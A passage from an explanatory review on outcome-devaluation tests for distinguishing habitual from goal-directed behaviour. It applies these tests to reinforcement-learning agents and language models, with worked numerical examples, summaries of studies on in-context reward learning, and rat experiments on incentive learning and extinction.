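A small example shows how the test can mislead. Action A has earned an outcome worth 1.0, and action B earns one worth 0.6. The experimenter reduces the value of A's outcome to 0, then runs 20 trials in which the agent chooses whichever action it values more. Each action still produces its outcome during these trials.

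A model-free agent enters the test with stored values of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. It updates them by Q ← Q + α(r − Q), which is the one-step case of a rule that *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) derives to reduce errors in predicted reward. Each try of A now gives a reward of 0, so after n tries its value is (1 − α)ⁿ. B still gives a reward of 0.6, so its value stays the same. The agent switches to B when A's value drops below 0.6.

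With α = 0.01, the value of A is 0.605 after 50 tries and 0.599 after 51. The agent would need 51 tries to switch, so it picks A on all 20 trials of the test. A memoryless network with frozen weights would do the same, since its α is effectively zero.

With α = 0.5, the value of A falls to 0.5 after one try, so the agent picks A once and B on the other 19 trials. A frozen recurrent network makes this update in its hidden state, whether the original preference for A came from the weights or from earlier in the episode. The agent has no record of what A produces. It starts with the same stored values as the slow learner and differs only in α. Any α above 0.4 would make it switch just as soon.

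A goal-directed agent has learned that A produces the outcome that is now worthless, so it picks B from the start.

| Agent | First choice | Choices of A in 20 trials | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, α = 0.01 | A | 20 | 0 |
| Model-free, α = 0.5 | A | 1 | 11.4 |
| Goal-directed | B | 0 | 12.0 |

If A's outcome had kept its value, all three agents would have picked A on every trial. Averaged over the test, devaluation therefore reduces choices of A by 0 percentage points in the slow learner, 95 in the fast learner and 100 in the goal-directed agent. An experimenter who saw only these averages would probably conclude, wrongly, that the fast learner was goal-directed. On the first trial alone, the reductions are 0, 0 and 100 points, so the fast learner matches the slow one.

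Real agents are less consistent, and a little randomness makes the remaining difference in the averages hard to detect. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance on each trial of taking the action it values less. The fast learner then picks A about 1.9 times in 20 on average, and the goal-directed agent picks it once. Either agent has about a 38% chance of picking A exactly once in a run, so that result barely helps the experimenter tell them apart. The first choice is still informative, because the fast learner picks A 95% of the time and the goal-directed agent 5% of the time.

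Lengthening the test, a common remedy for noisy data, makes the averages more misleading. In a 100-trial test without the randomness, the fast learner would pick A on 1% of trials, even closer to the goal-directed agent's 0%. The slow learner would pick A on 51%, so it too would begin to look sensitive to devaluation.

Not every agent with a memory switches so quickly. Run and Ding warn that old evidence in the context can keep an agent acting on conditions that no longer hold. For example, an agent trained on bandits that never change within an episode benefits from weighting all past rewards about equally. If it had earned 1.0 from A thirty times earlier in the episode, its average for A would drop below 0.6 only after 21 unrewarded tries. It would pick A on all 20 trials, like the slow learner, even though its hidden state was recording every outcome.

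The mice that Lee and colleagues trained fall between these extremes. If their licking changed exponentially, the time constants for an odour that stopped predicting water correspond to an α of about 0.02 without experience of reversals and 0.12 with it. An agent would need 27 tries of A before switching at the first learning rate and 5 at the second. The comparison is rough because licking after an odour is not a choice between two actions.

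## How much language models learn from outcomes in their context

A language model with frozen weights can read the results of its earlier choices but, unlike a meta-learner, may have had little training in acting on them. It was trained mostly to predict text, which often repeats itself. If the context records that the model chose A and got nothing, the model might switch to B, or it might choose A again because A already appears in the context, and researchers have found evidence of both.

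### Scores in the context

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same problem many times. After each attempt, they added the answer and its numerical score to the context and asked for another answer. In their main version, they alternated between asking for an answer different from all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model could give based on the high-scoring ones.

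One task was the Game of 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers arithmetically to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems when it had 50 attempts at each and could see its earlier attempts. It solved 49% when it made repeated attempts without seeing the earlier ones. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4.1 scored its own attempts by rating after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

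The method also helped in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments that supplies its own scores, where GPT-4.1 mini's final score was about 20% higher than with the alternatives. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the method improved the open-weight model Qwen3-32B's score from 22.5% to 46.7%, although the model reached 43.3% by criticising its own answers in words, without being given any scores.

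A model could benefit from seeing its earlier answers even if it ignored their scores. Song and colleagues report that performance dropped when the reward was absent, but their comparisons changed more than the information in the scores. In one, they set every score to 0, which marked all the earlier answers as failures. In another, they removed the scores and also instructed the model only to explore.

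Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a cleaner comparison. They let attempts accumulate as before but removed the scores, replaced them with random ones, or flipped them so that the best attempt carried the worst score:

flipped score = highest score + lowest score − true score.

Qwen-3.5-9B improved nearly as much with flipped scores as with true ones, on ScienceWorld and on two sets of programming problems. A learner that relied on the scores should do no better with flipped scores than with no record at all. Random or missing scores made no reliable difference either. With only 40 tasks in each set, Kwon and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect. On one set of programming problems, for example, the model passed 3.7 percentage points more of the tests with true scores than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0).

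In a further experiment, they showed six models the same five attempts at each problem and varied only the scores. Of 360 task-model pairs, just 14 were sensitive to reward, meaning that the model did better with true scores than with random scores, flipped scores or no record. In another 133 pairs, the record helped, but false scores worked at least as well as true ones. The remaining 213 pairs did not improve, so they give little evidence about what causes improvement. Only about a tenth of the 147 pairs that improved were therefore sensitive to reward. This may be an underestimate, because a tie between true and false scores counted as insensitivity, and ties are likely on problems that a model solves either way.

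The models made some use of the scores. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did reduce performance on ScienceWorld. The format of an outcome may therefore affect how much a model learns from it.

Song and colleagues examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an answer varied reliably with its score. This fits with both studies, since a score can affect a model's attention without changing its next answer much. The two groups also used different models and instructions, and Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters (weights), so larger models may respond more strongly.

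### Copying an action that failed

Kwon and colleagues also collected ten of Qwen-3.5-9B's programs for each problem and measured how often the model wrote one of them again. Without the record in its context, 16.3% of its answers matched one of the ten. With the programs in the context but no scores, 34.3% did. The figure was still about 27% when every program was scored 0, and about 30% when the model was explicitly told to try something different.

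The model wrote the worst program in the record 0.7% of the time when it wasn't shown the record, 3.1% of the time when the record had no scores, and 2.5% of the time when the record had true scores. The low score made the model less likely to write the program, but not by enough to cancel the effect of showing it the program. Moving the best program to the end of the record raised its rate from 3% to at least 13%, while moving the worst program there made little difference.

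In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found much stronger copying in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office, where they could issue commands to do things such as look up contacts and write files. When an agent's command fails, the software around it usually adds the command and its error message to the context. Gumaan made the failed commands by altering correct ones, so every model saw the same mistakes. He then measured how likely each model was to write the failed command next, out of four candidates. The probability averaged 0.06 before the failure entered the context and 0.54 afterwards.

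This rise could come from copying the command or from misreading the error. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. The total effect then splits into two parts:

change after a failure = change after a neutral record + further change due to the error message.

Gumaan measured these changes in the natural logarithm of the command's probability. The average rise was 17.4, or about 1 for each token of the command. The neutral record alone produced a rise of 14.5, so copying accounts for 83% of the effect. The error message added nearly 3, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty argument. In a second setting, where three of the models repaired Python programs, the error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

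Gumaan also compared a failure message with a success message after the same command, which is close to comparing a devalued group with its control group. In five of the six models, the effects of the two messages differed by less than 1 on the logarithmic scale, while recording the failure raised the total by 12 to 24. These models would probably show little devaluation effect in a rewarded test, because they would tend to repeat the action whether its result was good or bad.

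The repetition also appeared when a model chose its own commands. Over 24 tasks, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed commands were exact repeats of commands that had already failed.

Within each family of models, the larger ones copied less, though they were no better at using the error message. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan therefore declines to predict the model size at which the effect disappears, and did not test any frontier model.

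### Training a language model to learn across attempts

Developers can also train a language model much as Wang and colleagues trained their recurrent network. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* describes such a method, called ORBIT. The model gets three attempts at the same puzzle, keeps the record of earlier attempts in its context, and earns reward for every attempt that succeeds. A failed early attempt can therefore be useful if it helps the model succeed later.

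The researchers trained the model on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. They then froze its weights and tested it on two other games, navigating a maze and working out the hidden sequence in Mastermind. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rate on the third attempt.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, rewarded for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
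| Same games, rewarded across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

The trained model was also less likely to retrace its steps. After a failed first attempt, it visited an average of 4.7 new states in the second, compared with 1.6 for the original model. But training on single attempts raised this average to 4.1, so most of the increase did not depend on training across attempts. Success on the third attempt increased with model size across versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

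ORBIT should make relearning stronger, since it rewards models that change course after a failure. But the study does not measure how quickly a model would abandon a devalued action. In Mastermind, each guess reveals something about the hidden sequence, and in a maze, each step reveals part of the layout. A model could improve at these tasks by learning such facts without tracking which actions have been rewarded.

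### Applying these results to two options

Programming is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a two-option devaluation test. A model whose program fails has countless others to try, but if option A gives no reward, B is the only alternative. A model that hardly uses scores when writing code might still use them to choose between A and B.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports how DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two options. With settings that made their output nearly deterministic, the models chose the better option on 95% to 98% of trials. After an unrewarded trial, DeepSeek switched 2% of the time, Gemini-2.5 1% and GPT-4.1 10%. Gemini-2.5's rate was 51% with settings that made its output much more random. Staying with the better option can be sensible when it is rewarded only some of the time, so the low switching rates do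 not show how the models would respond to a lasting loss of value.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only one of two options was rewarded at first, and then the rewards reversed once and stayed reversed. Across 32 runs, Centaur moved away from the old option only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did. Its training had included a similar task with several reversals. A reversal gives an agent more reason to switch than devaluation does, because the other option also improves.

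Models can learn well from outcomes and still be slow to give up an old rule. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models outperformed people on a gambling task in which players use wins and losses to learn which decks of cards to choose. But in a card-sorting task where the correct rule changes, the models' most common error was sticking with the old rule.

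The wording of the test matters too. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), negative rewards led models to explore much more than formally equivalent positive ones, while informative names for the options reduced exploration. The study had few runs, but its results suggest that a fall in value from 1 to −1 may not have the same effect as a fall from 3 to 1.

Copying can even reverse the ranking of agents in a rewarded test. Suppose a goal-directed model knows that A now produces something worthless. On each trial, it repeats its previous choice with probability k. Otherwise it chooses by value, which means B 95% of the time. The last choice in its training record was A, so its probability of choosing A on test trial t is

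P(A on trial t) = 0.05 + 0.95 × kᵗ.

If k is 0.9, the goal-directed model picks A about 8.5 times in 20 trials. The fast model-free learner in the previous section, with the same 5% randomness, picked A about 1.9 times. By these totals, the model-free learner looks more goal-directed, even though it does not represent what A produces. If k is 0.5, the goal-directed model picks A about twice, so the two agents' totals are nearly the same. Both values of k are illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

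Copying also makes the first choice less informative. With k at 0.9, the goal-directed model chooses A first 90.5% of the time after devaluation and 99.5% of the time if the outcome has kept its value. This difference is 9 percentage points, compared with 90 without copying. The model-free learner would show no devaluation effect on the first trial, so the experimenter would need many runs to tell the two apart.

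A rewarded test can therefore err in either direction, because relearning can look like foresight and copying can hide it. The experimenter can measure both tendencies by adapting Gumaan's method to the two options. The context records one choice of A, followed by a good result, a bad result or a neutral acknowledgement, and the experimenter measures how likely the model is to choose A next. The difference in this probability between the good and bad results measures learning from the outcome, and the difference between the neutral record and no record measures copying. Since both tendencies may vary with the model, the wording and the sampling settings, the experimenter should keep these the same as in the devaluation test.

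### Outcomes that remain visible without a score

A model can still learn how its action turned out when the score is removed from its context. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra control simulated robots using camera images and readings of the robot's position. After each episode, the model rewrote a file of notes that it could read in the next episode. Normally it also learned whether it had officially succeeded and what score it had received.

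Yao and colleagues then repeated the procedure without these results. Every episode ended with the same message, and the record of earlier attempts left out success, score and the number of steps taken. Across eight tasks of 20 episodes each, the model succeeded 65.0% of the time without official results and 73.8% with them.

Yao and colleagues also compared the model with a version that kept no notes, using the last five episodes of four of these tasks. The version without notes succeeded in 35% of episodes. The model with notes succeeded in 95% with official results and 80% without them, so three quarters of its improvement over the version without notes remained when the results were hidden. These percentages come from only 20 episodes per condition, and the effect of hiding the results varied widely by task. Over the full 20 episodes, success at placing utensils in a holder fell from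 95% to 45%, while success at inserting a peg rose from 65% to 90%.

The model could still see much of what it had achieved. After each command, it received the robot's new position and could look at camera images, which might show, for instance, whether the peg was in the hole. It could compare these with a description of the finished task, based on a demonstration. The end of an episode may have been another clue, since the simulator stopped as soon as it registered success.

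A devaluation test could leak information in the same way. Suppose the experimenter has told a model that keys are now worthless, and the model fetches one out of habit. If the next observation lists the key among its possessions, the model can infer that the key earned it nothing and stop fetching keys, without being shown a score. GPT-4.1 likewise generated its own scores in the Game of 24. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to hide the key as well as the reward.

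## Teaching the agent the new value before the test

If an agent observes no outcomes during a test, it has to know beforehand that the outcome has lost its value. Otherwise even a goal-directed agent will keep acting, because it expects the outcome and still wants it. Experimenters can't assume the agent knows this, since a rat that was sick after drinking sucrose may keep working for sucrose until it next tastes some.

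### Tasting the food again

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment that Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and received lithium chloride either immediately or after a delay. In the extinction test, the sickness reduced pressing only in rats that had tasted sucrose again beforehand. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that devaluation takes two steps. The sickness first leaves a latent link between sucrose and illness. Then, through incentive learning, the rat discovers that sucrose is now unpleasant, but only when it next tastes it.

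Many devaluation procedures include the second step automatically. Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with sickness several times, so the rats tasted them again at each later pairing. A rat that eats its fill of a food also experiences it losing its appeal. A change in general hunger doesn't provide this experience. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report that rats trained to press for food while hungry did not immediately press less when well fed, and that rats trained while well fed did not immediately press more when hungry. Both changed their pressing only after eating that food in their new state. Burton and Balleine cite similar results for rewards whose value depends on thirst, drugs, body temperature or sexual motivation.

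Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s seemed to contradict this. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and became sick once after eating one of the foods. They then performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that in the earlier experiments, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach the sucrose, and panel pushing did decline without another taste. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so their lever presses and chain pulls came closer to the food in the sequence of actions.

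Balleine and colleagues tested whether an action's distance from the reward mattered. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one 30-minute session with sucrose. Half received lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the others six hours later. In extinction the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others (F(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the first action (F < 1). When the actions earned sucrose again two days later, the rats injected immediately soon performed both less.

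A second experiment showed that the first action depended on the value of sucrose, although the previous experiment alone could have made it look like a habit. This time, all 16 new rats received the injection immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, the experimenters removed the levers and chains and delivered 30 small amounts of sucrose to half the rats and water to the rest. The rats that tasted sucrose then did less of the first action in extinction (F(1,14) = 7.0), but tasting sucrose made no difference to the second action. The experimenters found no difference in aversion between the groups in the rewarded test, so the extra taste is unlikely to have merely strengthened the aversion.

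The immediate drop in the second action has more than one possible explanation. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of a lever or chain closely associated with sucrose may excite the rat, and that sickness removes this excitement. The rat could then do less of the action without working out what it produces. They also discuss the possibility that the two actions are associated with different features of sucrose, and that sickness first changes the value of the most noticeable ones.

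### A salty cue that became attractive at once

Behaviour sometimes changes without any new experience of the outcome. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) paired the appearance of a lever and a sound with a squirt of salt solution into rats' mouths. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. A different lever signalled sucrose, and a third signalled nothing.

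After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that created a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the solution had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the drugs had not made levers attractive in general. Once the appetite had passed, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, again without the rats tasting the concentrated solution.

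The rats must have learned that this lever predicted salt, since a stored value alone would have kept them away from it. But pressing the lever had never produced salt. The experiment therefore shows that the value of a learned cue can change immediately. It doesn't test whether the value of an action that had earned salt would also change immediately.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) considers two explanations for the contrast with lever pressing. Animals may evaluate cues and actions by different mechanisms, only one of which requires the animal to taste the outcome again. Or, as Daw and colleagues suggested in 2005, the goal-directed system may already have the new value, but with more uncertainty because the animal's state is unfamiliar. A model-free habit, whose certainty has not changed, then controls the action until another taste resolves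 the uncertainty. A prediction from a cue could be more certain because it does not also depend on what the action does. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open.

On either explanation, an animal that keeps pressing before it has tasted the devalued food may still have learned what pressing produces.

### Three routes for an artificial agent

Devaluation requires an outcome that the agent can perceive separately from the reward. In the bandits that Wang and colleagues used, playing an arm produced only a number, and reducing that number just makes the arm less rewarding. If the arm instead produces a blue token worth 1, the experimenter can make blue tokens worthless without changing the connection between arm and token. The agent can then learn the tokens' new value in three ways.

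The experimenter can teach the new value through further training, giving the agent blue tokens with a reward of 0 and letting the training algorithm update the weights. The new value is then stored in the weights, so the experimenter can clear the hidden state or context before the test without erasing it. But the same weights also produce the agent's other behaviour, so training on tokens can accidentally change which arm it chooses. Schulz and Scheuber list further side effects of training, including forgetting and a reduced ability to learn. They also warn that some training procedures store past experience and replay it. If the experimenter relabels old tokens in that store as worthless, the replay will teach the agent that the arm gives little reward, even though the agent never plays the arm during devaluation. If the old rewards remain, the replay will keep reinforcing the arm. The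 experimenter should therefore empty the store, and give a matched copy of the agent the same amount of training with a different token as the worthless one.

**Experience within the episode.** The experimenter freezes the weights and lets the agent collect blue tokens and see that they are worth 0. The agent now holds the new value only in its hidden state or context, so the test has to follow in the same episode, before either is cleared. An agent that has lost the new value will go back to playing the arm and look habitual. Clearing can also erase the agent's knowledge of what the arm produces, if it learned that earlier in the same episode.

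This route works only if the agent observes the reward or some other sign of the token's value. Changing the reward function has no effect on a network with frozen weights that receives no reward as input. A network that does receive reward may still treat a free, worthless token as the result of its last action. This could happen with Wang and colleagues' network, which received its last action together with its last reward. It might learn to distinguish free tokens from earned ones if its original training included free tokens of varying value.

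The experimenter can state the new value in the context, for example by telling a language model that blue tokens are now worthless. The model loses this information when the experimenter clears the context, unless it has copied the information into a notes file that it reads at the start of each conversation. Telling people the new value often works too. *On the origin of the reward function* notes that people frequently pursue outcomes because of instructions.

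A statement of the new value should name the token but not the arm. A model told that "arm A no longer gives reward" can avoid the arm without having learned what it produces. If the statement says only that blue tokens are now worthless, the model has to connect them to arm A using its weights or an earlier record in its context. The statement may also hint that the experimenter expects a change in behaviour. Telling a matched copy of the model that a different token is worthless controls for this, because both copies then get the same hint.

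Telling an agent the new value may not have the same effect as letting the agent experience it. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted to the face when it was clearly visible, but the people who had only been told about the shock did not react when the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously. Similarly, an agent might respond to a statement about tokens but not to direct experience of them, or the reverse.

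### Keeping the trained action out of the devaluation phase

If the agent is to learn the new value from experience, it must receive the worthless outcome without performing the trained action. In the earlier example, the agent has learned to value action A at 1.0 and action B at 0.6. The experimenter reduces the value of A's outcome to 0, presents that outcome three times, and then runs a test without feedback. Model-free and goal-directed agents both move a stored value halfway towards the reward they observe, but they update different values. The model-free agent updates the value of the action it has just taken, while the goal-directed agent updates the value of the outcome and calculates the value of A from that.

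| How the agent meets the outcome before the test | Model-free value of A | Model-free first choice | Goal-directed value of A | Goal-directed first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times, by taking A | 0.125 | B | 0.125 | B |
| Three times, without taking A | 1.0 | A | 0.125 | B |
| Not at all | 1.0 | A | 1.0 | A |

If the agents experience the devalued outcome by taking A, the model-free learner avoids A from the first trial of the test, so it looks goal-directed even though it has no record of what A produces. A single try of A before the test is enough to cause this. Hiding the outcomes during the test does not prevent it, because the learner has already relearned the value of A. If the agents never experience the devalued outcome before the test, the goal-directed agent looks habitual.

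In a language model, taking A during devaluation could also have the opposite effect. The context would contain three more choices of A, and the small models that Gumaan tested tended to repeat a recorded action even when it had failed.

Balleine and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the levers and chains before they gave the rats sucrose again. An experimenter can do the same for an artificial agent by disabling the trained action and delivering the outcome directly. The agent might still learn that the place where it found the worthless outcome is a bad one, and become less active there. The experimenter can control for this by testing the agent on a choice between two actions in the same place, because a lower value for the place should not favour either action.

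### Schulz and Scheuber's protocol

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a protocol that combines several of these choices, but they have not run it. They designed it to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour: weak goal-directed control and overly strong habits. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but more often kept responding for outcomes that the experimenters had told them were now worthless. Either explanation could account for this. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

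In the machine version, the experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and another extensively. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome for both, either silently in a separate phase or by telling them, and test them without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber add a test of whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome. They also propose silencing the pathway that connects cues directly to responses, if the experimenter can find one.

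| Explanation | Which copies keep responding | Knowledge of what each response earns | Effect of silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both, to a similar degree | Impaired | They still keep responding |
| Excessive habit | Only the copy with extended training | Intact | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Schulz and Scheuber do not describe the silent version in enough detail for anyone to run it. They do not specify whether the agents can make the trained response while its outcome has a reward of 0. If they can, a model-free learner will learn that the response earns no reward and will pass the later test. The experimenter should therefore present the outcome without the cue or the response. Schulz and Scheuber also do not specify whether the weights change during this phase, which determines whether the experimenter can clear the context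 before testing.

Extended training may also make an agent worse at learning that the outcome is worthless, which would complicate comparisons with brief training. Schulz and Scheuber cite work by Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that had relied too heavily on their earliest experience later learned the rest of their task poorly. If extended training has a similar effect, the copy trained for longer might keep responding after the briefly trained copy stopped, yet still know which response earned which outcome. Both results would match excessive habit, even if the agent was pursuing an outcome it still valued. Silencing the pathway could reveal the mistake, but Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have components separate enough for this.

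A simpler check is to offer the agent the devalued outcome alongside another one, with the trained responses unavailable, and see which it takes. Consumption tests serve the same purpose in experiments with rats. Running the check on spare copies of the agent keeps the agents in the main test from learning anything from it.

Telling the agents the new value avoids slow learning, but a language model's pretraining data includes text about habits, and the model may reproduce the pattern described there. Schulz and Scheuber would ask models from other developers to predict the results in advance, and would not count a match that those models predicted correctly as evidence for either explanation. They would also give the original, untrained agent a description of the training history. If it behaved like the trained copies, the experimenter could not attribute their behaviour to the training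 rather than to the description.

Running both versions on separate copies of an agent would help show why it fails the test. Suppose one copy keeps responding after the silent phase, but an identical copy stops when told only that the outcome is worthless. The second copy must have known which response earned that outcome, so the first probably continued because the silent phase had not taught it the new value, or had taught it in a form that did not affect its choice. The rats in the chain experiment were in a similar position before they tasted sucrose again.

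## What an agent infers when expected rewards stop

Once an agent has learned the outcome's new value, the experimenter must choose what the agent will observe after each choice in the test. An extinction test withholds reward from both the agent whose outcome was devalued and its control, but both can still learn from the missing reward.

### Zero, missing and hidden rewards

An experimenter can test without reward in several ways. One is to deliver a reward of 0 after every choice, which amounts to extinction for an agent that reads its reward as a number. Another is to remove the reward input or mark it as missing. With people and language models, the experimenter can also hide the outcome while telling them that it still counts.

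In a program, it is easy to confuse a missing reward with a reward of 0. Wang and colleagues' network received its last reward as one of its inputs, and performed at chance without it. Programmers often switch off such an input by setting it to 0, but the network also received 0 whenever an arm gave no reward. Because the two inputs are identical, a test meant to give no feedback becomes an extinction test. Other fixed numbers can also distort the test. If a model-free learner with α = 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5 after every choice, its value for A drops from 1.0 to 0.56 in three tries. If its value for B is 0.6, it then switches to B.

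Reinforcement learning theory mostly ignores this distinction because it assumes that the agent always observes its reward, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a framework that drops this assumption. A separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent observes of its reward. When the monitor withholds the reward, the agent receives a special symbol instead of a number, but the reward still counts towards the total the agent should maximise.

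Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent observes a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which costs it some reward. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, collecting the reward without observing it. But an agent that starts with the same high estimate for both coins keeps taking the small one, because it is closer and no observation ever lowers the estimate. Parisi and colleagues treat this as a failure of exploration, but in a devaluation test the experimenter wants the estimate to stay unchanged, so that a cached value of 1.0 is still 1.0 when the test ends.

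Some agents use a learned reward model to estimate missing rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that existing methods of this kind make assumptions that many real applications violate. If the model predicts reward from the action alone, the agent fills in 1 for A and its preference stays the same. If the model predicts reward from the outcome, the agent could work out that A produces a worthless token, fill in 0 and switch to B. That would be a genuine devaluation effect, because the agent would be using its knowledge of what A produces, much as a DYNA agent does.

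### Twenty trials in which nothing pays

In the running example, A's outcome has dropped in value from 1.0 to 0, while B's is still worth 0.6. Suppose both actions now earn a reward of 0 for 20 trials.

The fast model-free learner (α = 0.5) tries A, and its value for A halves to 0.5. B is now higher at 0.6, so the learner tries B next. B's value halves to 0.3, which puts A ahead again. The learner keeps alternating and picks A on 10 of the 20 trials. The slow learner (α = 0.01) picks A every time and still values it at 0.82 at the end. The goal-directed agent starts with A at 0 and B at 0.6. Even if each failure halves its expectation that B will produce anything, B's value stays above 0, so the agent never picks A.

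The table gives the number of times each agent picks A, alongside the number for a matched control whose outcome kept its value. The numbers for the goal-directed control are based on the assumption that it also halves its expectation of an outcome after each failure.

| Agent | Zero delivered, devalued | Zero delivered, control | No feedback, devalued | No feedback, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
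| Model-free, α = 0.01 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model-free, α = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Goal-directed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The fast learner correctly shows no devaluation effect in extinction, but the experimenter needs the control to see this. Without a control, the experimenter would see the agent choose A on every trial before the test and on half the trials during it, and might conclude that the agent was partly goal-directed.

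Extinction also halves the devaluation effect in the truly goal-directed agent. A's outcome has not been devalued for the control, but the control soon learns that A no longer produces it and starts trying B. The devalued agent and its control then differ by 10 trials, compared with 20 when neither observes anything.

### How many missing rewards it takes

An agent might lower a value each time an expected reward fails to arrive, and it might also infer that the experimenter has switched the rewards off. Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability, gives the number of missing rewards needed to justify that inference.

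Suppose the agent starts with a 5% probability that rewards are off, or odds of 1 to 19. If they are off, a missing reward is certain. If they are still on and normally arrive on a proportion p of trials, a missing reward has a probability of 1 − p. After n missing rewards in a row,

odds that rewards are off = (0.05 / 0.95) × (1 / (1 − p))ⁿ.

If an agent is used to reward on 90% of trials, each unrewarded trial makes the odds that rewards have stopped 10 times higher. The probability that they have stopped rises from about 5% to 34% after one unrewarded trial and 84% after two. If the agent is used to reward on only 10% of trials, each unrewarded trial multiplies the odds by just 1.11.

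| Trials rewarded in training | Missing rewards before "off" is more likely than not | Rewards the agent would have expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 28 | 2.8 |

An agent that concludes rewards have stopped has little reason to care which action it takes. If B is worth 0.6 on average while rewards are on, a goal-directed agent should value it at 0.6 × (1 − the probability that they are off). After training with reward on 90% of trials, B's advantage over the devalued action falls from 0.6 to about 0.10 after two missing rewards and 0.01 after three. The agent should still prefer B, but a little randomness would hide such a small preference. After training with reward on 10% of trials, the advantage is still 0.56 after three missing rewards. An experimenter using extinction therefore has the least time to measure a preference in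 agents trained with reliable rewards.

A meta-learner could learn some version of this inference, but what it infers will depend on its training tasks. If the better arm often changed during training, it may treat a missing reward as a sign that B is now better. It would then switch from A to B at once, whether or not the experimenter had devalued A's outcome.

### Animals used to unreliable rewards

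Animals also tend to persist longer after intermittent reward. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* reports that when only one training trial in ten brings reward, extinction takes ten times as many unrewarded trials. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* reports that rats' responding took about three times as many trials to start declining after reward on 33% of trials as after reward on every trial, and five times as many after reward on 20%. Its explanation is that extinction depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive, which the last column of the table shows.

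The simple model-free rule predicts the opposite. An animal rewarded on 10% of trials would finish training with a low stored value, so it should give up sooner.

Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, derived the slower extinction after intermittent reward from a fuller version of the Bayesian calculation. It compares two descriptions of the animal's history, one in which the chance of reward stayed the same and one in which it changed at some point. The second description needs three numbers instead of one (the chance before, the chance after and the time of the change), so it has to fit the history better to justify the extra complexity. The number of unrewarded trials needed to make the second description more likely grew roughly in proportion to the number of training trials per reward. An agent may not need to do this calculation explicitly. *Gradual extinction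 prevents the return of fear* describes a reinforcement learning agent, built by Redish and colleagues, that used the time since its last reward to recognise which situation it was in and also extinguished more slowly after intermittent reward.

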